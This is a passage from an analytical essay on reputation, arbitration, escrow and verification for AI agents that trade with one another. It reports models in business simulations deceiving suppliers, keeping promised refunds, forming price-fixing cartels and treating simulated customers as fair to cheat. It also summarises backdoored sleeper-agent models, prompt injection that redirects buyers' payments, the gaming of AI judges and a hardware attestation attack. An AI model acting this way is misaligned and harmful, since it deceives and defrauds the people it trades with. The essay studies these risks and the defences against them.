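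The payment companies' systems already produce plenty of records, but according to Mondaq, these are hard to keep, authenticate, and link to a particular payment. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises companies to record what the customer reviewed and approved, when, and under what conditions, and not to rely on a voice prompt or a ticked box alone. It also recommends stating how much discretion the agent has over anything the customer didn't specify, which is the point in dispute over the shoes.

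Poor evidence can exclude honest agents altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that a merchant may have to bear the cost of a disputed card payment unless it can show that the customer authorised it. Without an accepted way to prove this for agents, merchants are likely to use their existing fraud controls, which block agents. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already decide who is liable, but that practical proof of delegated authority is missing. GLEIF would benefit if agents had to carry such identifiers, but the law firms describe much the same gap.

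Proof becomes harder when agents hire other agents. Suppose a firm lets its purchasing agent spend 100, and the agent gives three sub-agents permission to spend 100 each. Every purchase can have a valid authorisation even though the total reaches 300. An arbitrator would need the whole chain of permissions and a running total.

Even a perfect cryptographic chain does not show whether the work was good. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, treats whether the cryptographic proof is valid and whether the seller fulfilled the contract as separate questions.

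### Fixed rules or judgment?

Code can settle some disputes without a judge by applying a rule the parties agreed on in advance. For example, a contract might refund the buyer if no file arrives within ten seconds. Settling disputes this way costs little, the result is predictable, and there is no judge to bribe. But a seller can satisfy that rule with an empty file. Requiring "useful" data would rule out the empty file, but someone would then have to decide what is useful.

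Fisher and McCormack point out that contract law depends on ideas such as reasonableness and good faith, which fixed code can't apply. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, included arbitrators in his design. The smart contracts later built on blockchains must give the same result on every computer, so they have to send questions of judgment elsewhere.

Language models could answer such questions cheaply. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private arbitration provider, launched an AI arbitrator in late 2025. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes it as a tool for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, and Law360 gives a limit of $25,000. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the parties submit their claims and evidence and check the system's summary of them. The system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator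 reviews, revises and finalises. The AAA says early tests were 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but those figures don't measure how often the draft awards were right.

Other projects do without a human judge. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that a group of 27 companies launched Internet Court on 10 July. It is an open standard that connects existing systems for identity, contracts, escrow and disputes. It can send a dispute to GenLayer, where several language models judge the case together, or to Kleros and UMA, two older blockchain services. The article discloses that The Sociable has a business link to a company it mentions, and it doesn't give the number of disputes decided. Heurist's marketplace listing, *internetcourt* (2026), describes a March 2026 version that ran on a test network and had been installed six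 times through the marketplace. In that version, an outcome applied at once if the parties agreed on it; otherwise an AI jury chose one side or declared the case undetermined.

Kleros uses human jurors, who must stake tokens to be eligible. Its co-founder, Federico Ast, says that jurors who try to game the system lose money on average, while honest ones make money. Abba Baba, a company that runs escrow for agents, tried having other users vote on disputes, but dropped this because votes took 48 hours and were easy to manipulate. It now offers an AI judge that it says decides in 30 seconds, with no filing fee.

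If complaining is free, liars will do it as well as real victims. Suppose a judge awards 10 to nine in ten real victims and to one in ten liars. A false complaint is then worth 1 on average, so every dishonest buyer will file one, and an honest seller would lose half its profit if all its buyers did so. A fee between 1 and 9 deters liars but still leaves real victims a reason to complain. Refunding the fee to anyone who wins works better, because a fee of 1.12 then makes lying unprofitable and costs a real victim only about 0.11 on average.

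That calculation treats the judge's mistakes as random, but a party may be able to cause them on purpose. If the court uses a model that anyone can run, a dishonest seller can privately test a thousand versions of its statement and submit the one that wins. An error rate of 10% on ordinary statements would be a poor guide to how often a determined cheat would win. The attacks that manipulated service descriptions to change which seller an agent chose suggest that this danger is realistic. A court can make this testing harder by choosing at random among different models after both sides have submitted their statements. It can also present the two statements in both orders, which would reveal a model that favours whichever side it reads first. Serious cases would still need a right of appeal to a human.

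### Making the loser pay

In the law merchant model, the loser pays the award so that it can keep trading under the same name. An agent with a disposable wallet can ignore the award and return under another name, so it will pay only if starting again costs more than the award.

If newcomers face the five-trade probation described earlier and δ = 0.95, starting again costs the seller 8.60 in lost profit. The seller would therefore pay an award of 8.50, which is enough to deter cheating, but would refuse to refund the full 10. With a six-trade probation, starting again costs 10.07, so the seller would pay the full refund. Getting victims their money back therefore requires a slightly longer probation than deterring cheating does.

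An award against money in escrow or a stake can be collected whether or not the loser agrees to pay. Abba Baba's system, for example, applies the decision to the contract that holds the payment. But the victim can recover only what the seller has locked up. If a false price report costs 10 and leads the buyer's agent to lose 500 on another trade, returning the 10 covers 2% of that loss.

For the rest, the victim needs a person or firm with assets. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award against a named loser. Fisher and McCormack note that an agent paying through a company such as Stripe benefits from that company's identity checks, while an agent paying from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet leaves the other party with nobody to pursue.

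Fisher and McCormack's paper is also the AAA's framework for agent disputes. McCormack heads the AAA, and Fisher runs a company called Integra Ledger. They want every transaction to establish four things:

- a human who is ultimately behind the agent;
- the organisation that person acts for;
- the agreed terms and the law that governs them;
- the limits of the agent's authority.

The checks can be light for a two-dollar purchase and strict for a contract worth millions. An arbitrator with these four facts would know whom to summon, which rules to apply and where to enforce the award. The paper is a proposal, though, and doesn't set up a tribunal or give the cost of a hearing.

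Fisher and McCormack argue that a cheat would have to defeat all four layers at once. I doubt that the layers are so independent. They say that proof of an organisation's identity ultimately rests on a person claiming to act for it. Fisher and McCormack cite FBI figures showing that criminals who exploit this gap by email took over $2.9 billion in the United States in 2023. Someone who impersonates a finance director may get past the second and fourth layers with the same lie. And a seller that uses its real name and has full authority can still deliver bad work. The framework helps the victim find that seller, but deterrence depends on the threat of an award.

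The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a second paper, in which McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman predict that courts will otherwise decide these cases under doctrines not designed for agents, at high cost and with unpredictable results. An arbitration clause doesn't guarantee that a dispute will stay out of court. Law360 reports that recent American and Canadian decisions suggest judges may be critical of arbitration clauses in the terms of cryptocurrency exchanges. A clause that an agent accepted without showing it to anyone could draw the same criticism.

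### Claims worth less than a hearing

Traditional arbitration handles disputes over sums far larger than most agent payments. At the International Chamber of Commerce, a leading forum for business disputes, the median new case in 2025 was worth $5 million, according to Pinsent Masons. The smallest was just under $2,500, about 9,600 times the average x402 payment. The AAA's savings of 35% are too small to close that gap, particularly when a human still has to finalise each award.

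The law merchant model explains why small claims fail. Suppose a complaint about a 10-cent job costs the buyer $50. The buyer won't complain unless the award is at least $50. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a profit of 2 cents per job, a seller would pay that much to stay in business only if it made at least about 280 sales a round. A large hub would pay, but for a smaller seller, any award large enough to make the buyer complain is more than the seller would pay.

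Automatic rules can bring the cost down. *Agent Legal Context*, a draft specification for attaching legal terms to agents' transactions, lets software settle disputes below a stated threshold, such as $1,000. It requires a process run by people, for example at the American Arbitration Association, to be available for larger disputes and any that the software can't settle. The terms have to disclose this in advance. But the vendor sets the threshold, and a vendor that also wrote the rules could favour itself. A marketplace that earns money from both sides would be better placed to write them, or buyers' agents could refuse to deal under rules they haven't approved.

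The simplest automatic rule is to refund everyone who complains. But if 20% of buyers lie, the refunds take an honest seller's whole profit. The marketplace could limit automatic refunds to a small share of each buyer's past spending, so that a new wallet gets none.

When a seller takes 10 cents each from 100,000 buyers, it makes more sense to combine the claims. One hearing over $10,000 that costs $2,000 would still return 8 cents to each buyer. The arbitrator wouldn't need to examine every sale. If half of a random sample of 400 deliveries were worthless, the true share would very probably be between 45% and 55%. Payments on a public blockchain also show who paid, so the refunds could go straight to the buyers' wallets.

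A specialist firm might bring such a case for a tenth of the proceeds. It could have its own agents make regular test purchases to find dishonest sellers. Sellers would have a strong incentive to forbid combined claims in their terms, so the marketplace would need to admit only sellers who accept such claims.

The seller's own wallets could also claim a share. Suppose real buyers are owed $10,000 and the only recoverable money is the seller's $5,000 stake. The buyers would get back half of what they lost. If the seller had also made $10,000 of purchases from itself, its wallets could claim half the stake, and the real buyers would get back only a quarter of their losses. The arbitrator would therefore have to exclude wallets linked to the seller before dividing the money, using the same tracing of funds that exposes false reviews.

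## Can anything replace shame and knowledge of a counterpart's character?

Pursuing a seller over 10 cents rarely recovers what it costs, so the cheapest protection in small trades is a seller that wouldn't cheat even if nobody could punish it. Some merchants were like that because shame, honour or religious duty made cheating painful in itself, and other traders tried to judge from a man's manner and habits whether he felt that way. An AI agent would need something else to make it deal honestly and some way for a stranger to know that it will.

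### Why honesty has to be visible

The economist Robert Frank connected the two in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions can serve people's interests by making them act against those interests in the moment. Guilt worth more than 8, like the shame in the running example, keeps a seller honest even in his last trade. Anger can similarly protect a potential victim. Someone known to pursue thieves no matter what he loses by it seldom has to, because thieves choose victims who are less likely to pursue them.

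Guilt makes a seller better off only if buyers can detect it. Suppose a job is priced at 10 and worth 12 to a buyer who can't tell honest sellers from cheats. The buyer gains 2 from an honest seller and loses 10 to a cheat, so it will buy only if at least five sellers in six are honest. Below that share nobody buys, and honest sellers lose their income too. If buyers can recognise the honest sellers, those sellers get all the business.

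Cheats then have a reason to imitate honest people. Frank argued that some signs of emotion are hard to fake because people can't fully control their faces and voices. He still expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, because people stop checking character when cheats are rare. Suppose a buyer can check a seller's character with perfect accuracy at a cost of 0.3. Once more than 97% of sellers are honest, the average loss from not checking is less than 0.3, so buyers stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again.

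He later tested the idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Students talked in small groups for up to half an hour, then played a single game in which they could secretly cheat each other. They also predicted whether their partners would cheat. The people they expected to cheat did so more than half the time, roughly twice the overall rate, so the predictions were far from certain but still useful for judging a stranger.

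Nobody has found an equivalent sign in AI agents. An operator can make an agent sound warm and sincere with one line of instructions. Anthropic's account of the office marketplace mentioned earlier, *Project Deal* (2026), gives a harmless example. An agent arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its principal's dog apologised for a delay, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. People learn about each other from small talk like this, but the agent's story was made up.

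### Trained honesty

Developers train models to be honest, and a buyer needs to know only how often an agent delivers, not whether anything in the model resembles guilt. If the work is worth 12 to the buyer and the price is 10, the buyer can accept a seller's agent that cheats by delivering nothing in up to one trade in six without losing money on average.

However, an operator can replace an honest model or change its instructions more easily than a merchant could discard his conscience. Training models to be honest therefore protects buyers mainly when the operator is honest or careless. It protects them from a dishonest operator only if the model refuses to help and the operator can't find another that will.

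Honest conduct also depends on the situation. The most detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with late deliveries. Its score depends only on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs, and its instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

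In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human names hid which model was which. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, describes a prompt that also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

Some of the models broke promises. Inc. reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which finished its year with about $8,017, offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided to keep the money. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. Claude World says the model had bought from competitors, and that the claim won it a 40% price cut. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successes.

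Newer models did not steadily improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still agreed with rivals to fix prices, though less often than earlier models, and had stopped the other misconduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten.

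In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it to a rival with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs interprets such passages as signs of a model that wants to misbehave but doesn't want to think of itself as bad. The written reasoning can't establish that motive, but it does show that a model can state the rule correctly and still break it, so a buyer learns little by asking an agent whether cheating is wrong.

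Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. This makes the results a less reliable guide to real markets, where the same model might behave better. It also suggests that an operator could get an honest model to cheat real buyers by telling it they were simulated.

Claude Opus 5 was tested in the Arena in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes to get better prices from suppliers. Over six runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Agents could report misconduct to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

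Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little. The difference between the two models comes to about $108 per run, or 1.5% of the roughly $7,000 with which, according to TechFeed, Opus 5 finished. Sol ended with about $7,400 and won. (The two models may not have received the same number of complaints.)

Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These breaches are harder to judge, because some of the agreements were meant to keep prices high, and customers benefit when such agreements collapse.

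Anthropic nevertheless calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, as measured by the company's own automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be correct. The audit covers many kinds of situation, while a seller's customers face only one, in which the model holds their money and has been told to make a profit. A buyer would therefore learn less from the audit score than from a test in which the agent could gain by cheating and nobody would punish it.

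Explicit rules may help. TechRepublic recommends that companies that tell an AI agent to maximise profit also forbid it to make false claims or refuse valid refunds. It cites a study of AI systems managing other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But a customer normally can't see the instructions a seller gives its agent, and the seller can change them after the customer has paid.

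### Can people tell how good an agent is?

Project Deal provides some evidence on whether people can judge an agent from its results. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded over 500 listed items in the company's chat system without consulting the employees they represented. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees exchanged real goods based on one of the Opus-only runs, which produced 186 deals.

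The weaker model cost people money. When Anthropic compared sales of the same items, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median item cost $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

Their principals hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed run, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A group of 28 is too small to rule out that people noticed something, but they saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, while a real customer would see only one.

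None of these agents cheated, since striking a poor bargain doesn't break a promise. But the result still matters for trust, because customers can't use ratings to warn others about a fault they don't see. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the prices people got, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. In this market, knowing which model was negotiating would have been more useful than knowing how it had been told to behave.

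An agent that buys for a person has to judge sellers too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study how well agents do this. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors that offered particular items and features, then questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase succeeded only if it met every requirement, and a lower price made it worth more to the customer.

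The researchers gave some businesses false signs of good character, such as invented awards, certificates and customer reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Two small models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more payments to those businesses. Because the researchers wrote the false claims themselves, the experiment measures how well buyers' agents resist deception, not how often sellers' agents would deceive.

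Even accurate signs would have had little effect on many of these purchases, because a seller's good character can't affect a buyer's agent's choice unless the agent waits for a second offer. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. More choice often reduced customers' total gains, which fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they may compare offers more carefully.

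### Programs that read each other

In principle, code could reveal a trader's intentions more clearly than any human face. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this makes possible the one-off cooperation between programs mentioned earlier. Take a single meeting with the payoffs from Friedman and Resnick's model, where the first number in each pair is yours:

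| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| You cheat | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, you earn more by cheating, so two ordinary players both cheat and earn nothing. In Tennenholtz's version, each player hands over a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

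The programs match, so each player earns 1. A player who submits any other program can earn at most 0, because the opponent's program will then cheat. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they will never meet again. The program serves as a conditional promise that the other player can verify before relying on it.

Exact matching is fragile because one extra space in either program would ruin the deal. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright, say, 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, even if their code differs. Each simulates the other, which simulates the first, until one of them cooperates outright and the rest copy it. A program that always cheats earns 2 in only 5% of meetings, or 0.1 on average, compared with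 1 for cooperating. The drawback is computing time, because two of these programs need an average of 19 nested simulations to reach a decision.

This is much harder to apply to a language model. Its program consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can find a line among them that instructs it to deliver the work. Researchers can identify some of what the numbers represent, but they can't yet use them to predict what a model will do in every situation. The agent's behaviour can also change with its instructions and the text it reads during the job, neither of which is in the weights.

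A model can also be trained to misbehave only under a hidden condition. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a buyer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would not have found it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some simpler kinds of model even a person who can read every weight can't efficiently find such a condition.

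Using the same model doesn't solve the problem either. A buyer's agent that finds the seller runs the same model might predict the seller's behaviour by asking what it would do in the seller's place. But that prediction could be wrong, because the seller has different instructions and already holds the money. A match also doesn't show that the model is honest, since two copies of a model that cheats whenever it is paid in advance would match too.

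Program equilibrium is more practical if the promise doesn't have to come from the model. Each side can put its money under the control of a short program that both can read, and leave the negotiating to its model. The escrow contracts described earlier work this way, though on their own they can enforce only promises that a simple program can check.

### Proving which software runs

Readable code is useful only if the seller runs it. The strongest evidence is attestation by secure hardware, a signed statement from a chip about the software it has loaded. The program runs in a part of the chip designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it together with a random number that the counterpart has just sent. Including the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement. The counterpart checks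 the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. It doesn't show whether the program will deal honestly, and a thief's software can have a valid attestation. The fingerprint is useful once someone has tested the program behind it. Suppose an auditor runs an agent through 1,000 varied sales and it never cheats. A buyer who sees the same fingerprint can be about 95% confident that the agent cheats in fewer than 0.3% of similar sales. Neither the auditor nor the seller has to show the buyer the weights. Buyers could also use attestation to detect when an operator has replaced the model behind a good record, which they can't learn from today's registries.

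The inference applies only to sales like those in the test, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a simulation would invalidate it. The fingerprint must also cover the agent's instructions, because an operator could otherwise load the audited model and tell it to refuse every refund. The fingerprint can't cover the memories an agent collects as it works. Many agents use a model on another company's computers, and that company must then provide the attestation for the model.

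The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. With a device that cost less than $1,000 to build, they read the traffic between a processor and its memory and extracted the keys used to sign attestations on recent Intel machines. The attack requires physical access, which protects a large cloud company's customers from outsiders but doesn't protect a buyer from an operator that owns the machine. In the running example, such an operator gains $8 by stealing on a $10 job, so it would recover the cost of the device within 125 such thefts.

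Buyers can also test a model from outside, without special hardware. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Language models vary their wording, so the method collects several answers to each prompt and tests statistically whether the two sets could have come from the same source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from the original's. Some may have compressed the model to save money, which changes its answers without necessarily making them worse.

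A single test of this kind is too weak to justify a boycott. Suppose one provider in ten substitutes another model, and the test wrongly flags 5% of honest providers. About 37% of the flagged providers will then be innocent. If the buyer repeats the test with new prompts and acts only when a provider fails both, that figure drops to about 4%, provided the errors are independent. However, the buyer also misses more cheats. A provider that recognises the test prompts can pass by sending them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

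The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. This is easy to get if anyone can download the model, but only the developer has a trusted copy of a private one. Like attestation, passing the test identifies the software but does not show how it will treat a customer.

### Honest agents turned against their principals

A well-tested model running on secure hardware for an honest operator can still do serious harm if somebody else takes control of it. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they don't always keep the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide commands in a product description or an email, a technique called prompt injection. A dishonest trader could deceive a merchant's factor about the price of pepper, but he couldn't make the factor work for him by hiding instructions in the cargo.

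Bansal and colleagues tried this in their simulated market. One business added a fake system instruction to its description, telling customers' agents always to choose it. In a stronger version, the business announced an emergency, claiming that one competitor had closed because of food poisoning and that others were under investigation for fraud. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, these attacks often redirected every payment to the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but under the stronger attack the attacker received an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments in the restaurant market. Sonnet 4.5 was again almost unaffected.

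Models have since become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that this is where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in its tests of agent safety. But an attacker can keep trying new wording, and may not need hidden commands at all. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI agent that ran a shop in their newsroom to give away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

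Reputation is a poor remedy for attacks hidden in the pages an agent reads. A record shows how an agent usually behaves, but an agent can complete 10,000 purchases correctly and fail on the next because that page is the first to contain an effective attack. The agent's operator then gets the bad rating, while the attacker keeps the money. A good reputation can also attract attackers, because other agents will believe messages from a trusted agent and accept larger orders from it. And a penalty can't deter an agent that, as far as its reasoning shows, believes its instructions are legitimate.

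Limits in ordinary code, such as the spending caps discussed earlier, work better because no text can make the code grant an exception. The code can also block payments to sellers the principal hasn't approved. The operator can also divide the work between two models. One reads the listings and passes on only an item number and a price. The other never sees the listings and decides whether to buy. An attacker can still corrupt the price but can't send the second model a command. With this division, the agent will miss some good offers, such as a discount that a seller explains in a sentence. In the newsroom shop, requiring a person's approval for any sale below cost would have prevented the loss of the PlayStation.

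The merchants' penalties are still useful if they fall on whoever wrote the hostile text. A seller that puts such text in its own listing leaves evidence that anyone can check, so a marketplace can exclude the seller and confiscate its stake. If a stranger plants the text in a customer review, the seller may not know about it, and a competitor could do this to get the seller excluded. The marketplace would have to find out who posted the review and who received the money before punishing anyone.

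## What does the speed of agent trade change?

A seller that cheats can keep trading while the marketplace works out whom to punish. The detection lag is the time between the seller's first offence and the moment when others stop trading with it. A factor, who traded on a merchant's behalf, could cheat few people in that time because he traded about as slowly as news travelled, whereas an AI agent can make thousands of sales before anyone reads the first complaint.

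### How long the news took

Most of the letters preserved in the Cairo Geniza travelled with other traders, by boat or camel train, according to Posen Library's *Correspondence in the Early Medieval World*. News of a fraud therefore usually moved no faster than goods.

Buckley, Cholakkalakath and Noily report in *Travel and Rhetoric in the Letter of an Aspiring Indian Ocean Trader* that letters from Tripoli, in Libya, reached Alexandria in 25 days. One letter took 50 days to go up the Nile from Fustat to Qus, a trading town two or three weeks away when the river was high. The trader they study probably left home in August 1102, bound for India. On 28 October 1103 he was still waiting for a ship across the ocean, though he had apparently spent about nine months of that time in Fustat.

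Suppose a factor in Tripoli receives a consignment from Egypt every ten days and steals one. The news takes 25 days to reach Alexandria, where merchants then stop shipping to him. If the voyage west takes as long, goods already at sea keep arriving for another 25 days. He can steal five more consignments before the boycott takes effect.

Historians disagree about how far such news spread. Greif originally wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily ended relations with Abun ben Sadaqa after the embezzlement charge in Jerusalem. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the reproaches came from 315 miles away, well short of Sicily.

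### Why trading speed cancels out

In the running example, a seller that cheats *N* times before exclusion earns 10 each time. Those thefts are worth

10(1 + δ + … + δᴺ⁻¹) = 10(1 − δᴺ)/(1 − δ),

and honest trade is worth 2/(1 − δ), so honesty pays when

δᴺ ≥ 0.8.

With one theft, δ must be at least 0.8, as before. It must be at least about 0.96 for the factor in Tripoli, who can steal six consignments, and about 0.998 for a seller that can cheat 100 times.

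This seems to make fast trade hopeless, but a fast seller also has less time to wait for its next trade, so its δ is naturally closer to 1. Let Δ be the time between trades, and let *r* be the rate at which the seller discounts the future, including the chance that it leaves the market. Then δ = exp(−*r*Δ). A detection lag of length *L* has room for *N* = *L*/Δ trades, and the condition becomes

exp(−*rL*) ≥ 0.8.

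The time between trades doesn't affect whether cheating is profitable, because faster trade increases both what a cheat can steal before exclusion and the future profits the cheat loses by the same proportion.

Taking logarithms gives *L* ≤ 0.223/*r*. If interest is negligible, 1/*r* is the average time the seller expects to stay in the market, so exclusion has to come within about 22% of that time.

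| Seller | Expected stay | Longest lag that deters | Thefts possible in that lag | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor, one consignment a month | 20 years | 4.5 years | 54 | 540 |
| Agent, one sale a minute | 30 days | 6.7 days | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Agent, one sale a second | 30 days | 6.7 days | 578,000 | 5.8 million |

If an operator expects to use a wallet for only an hour, buyers would have to exclude it within 13 minutes, which is much harder. Buyers also have less time when margins are thin. If the work costs 9.5 instead of 8, they have to exclude the operator within about 5% of the time it expects to use the wallet.

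### Where speed still matters

As the last column of the table shows, a lag that should deter a seller according to the formula can still ruin its buyers if the seller is less patient than they thought. A stake therefore has to cover every sale made during the lag. At 8 per sale, that is four times what an honest seller earns in the same period, so a one-week lag requires a stake of four weeks' profit, however fast the seller trades. The stake doesn't grow relative to income, but a fast seller needs a large sum before it has earned anything.

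The cancellation also assumes that a cheat sells no faster than an honest seller, but a cheat could sell faster because it doesn't have to do the work. If cheating lets a seller expected to stay 30 days sell ten times as fast, the longest safe lag falls from 6.7 days to about 14.5 hours.

In other cases speed helps buyers. Some kinds of cheating become visible only after a certain number of trades, however long those take. Suppose buyers need 100 deliveries to notice that a seller has been skimping on quality. A factor who handled four consignments a year could have skimped for 25 years, while an agent making one sale a second could do so for less than two minutes.

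### How quick reactions can destroy cooperation

Buyers often can't learn for certain whether a seller cheated, because a late or faulty file may be an accident. So far, we have assumed that they eventually can.

Suppose one honest sale in 10,000 looks like a theft, and buyers permanently exclude any seller that appears to steal. The seller expects to stay for 30 days, and buyers take an hour to exclude a real thief. At one sale a minute, honest trade is worth about 16,200 and cheating about 600. At one sale a second, cheating is worth about 36,000, but honest trade is worth only about 19,900 because an honest seller can expect a false alarm within three hours. The buyers' evidence about each sale is equally good at both speeds, but the faster seller risks a false alarm sixty times as often.

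Buyers might respond by demanding stronger evidence. Two results in game theory show that this doesn't always work.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who work together repeatedly but see only imperfect signs of each other's effort. It compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and quicker reporting of accumulated information. If partners could observe each other perfectly, all three changes would have the same effect. With imperfect signs, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but quicker decisions and reports harm it when the rate is already low.

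In their model, signs of cheating or effort arrive as separate events. If cheating makes bad events such as breakdowns more frequent, partners can punish after a breakdown, and some cooperation survives even when they act very often. If effort instead makes good events such as sales more frequent, partners have to punish when no sale occurs. In a very short period there is usually no sale however hard both partners work, so cooperation collapses.

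Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), reach a harsher result for two firms that sell the same product and try to keep its price high by limiting output. They assume that:

- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
- the firms can react to it quickly;
- the price depends on total output, so it doesn't reveal which firm cheated.

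As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn with no agreement. Letting them pay each other doesn't help. The result also holds for partners whose joint profit depends on their combined effort.

The gain from cheating for one period shrinks in proportion to the length of the period. If alarms are to deter cheating, however, the chance of a false alarm shrinks only roughly with the square root of that length. Firms that decide 100 times as often therefore have about a tenth as many false alarms per decision, but about ten times as many per day. As decisions become more frequent, mistaken price wars eventually cancel out all the firms' gains from cooperating.

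The firms can't solve this problem by agreeing to judge only the average price over a longer period, because they still see the price in the meantime. After a run of high prices, a firm can overproduce with little risk of setting off a price war.

### A simple case

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the idea in a laboratory game with two firms (*Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion*, 2019). Each firm sells 3 or 4 units. If both sell 3, each earns 2 per period on average. If one cheats by selling 4, it earns 4 and the other loses 1. If both sell 4, neither earns anything. The expected price is 6 when both sell 3 and 5 when one cheats, but random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.3 blur the difference.

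Suppose the firms treat a low average price as an alarm, after which both sell 4 units forever. Let *f* be the chance of an alarm when both hold back, and *d* the chance when one cheats. Cheating doubles a firm's income until the next decision but makes the alarm more likely. Cooperation lasts if

δ(1 + *d* − 2*f*) ≥ 1.

The table uses the alarm level most favourable to cooperation and the experiment's discount rate of 0.1 per period.

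| Periods between decisions | δ | *f* | *d* | δ(1 + *d* − 2*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 9.9% | 30.3% | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 11.9% | 46.3% | 1.003 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 11.8% | 55.8% | 0.980 |

The two firms can sustain cooperation only when there are two periods between decisions. With one period, they have too little evidence to tell cheating from bad luck. With three, a firm can profit from cheating for too long before the other responds.

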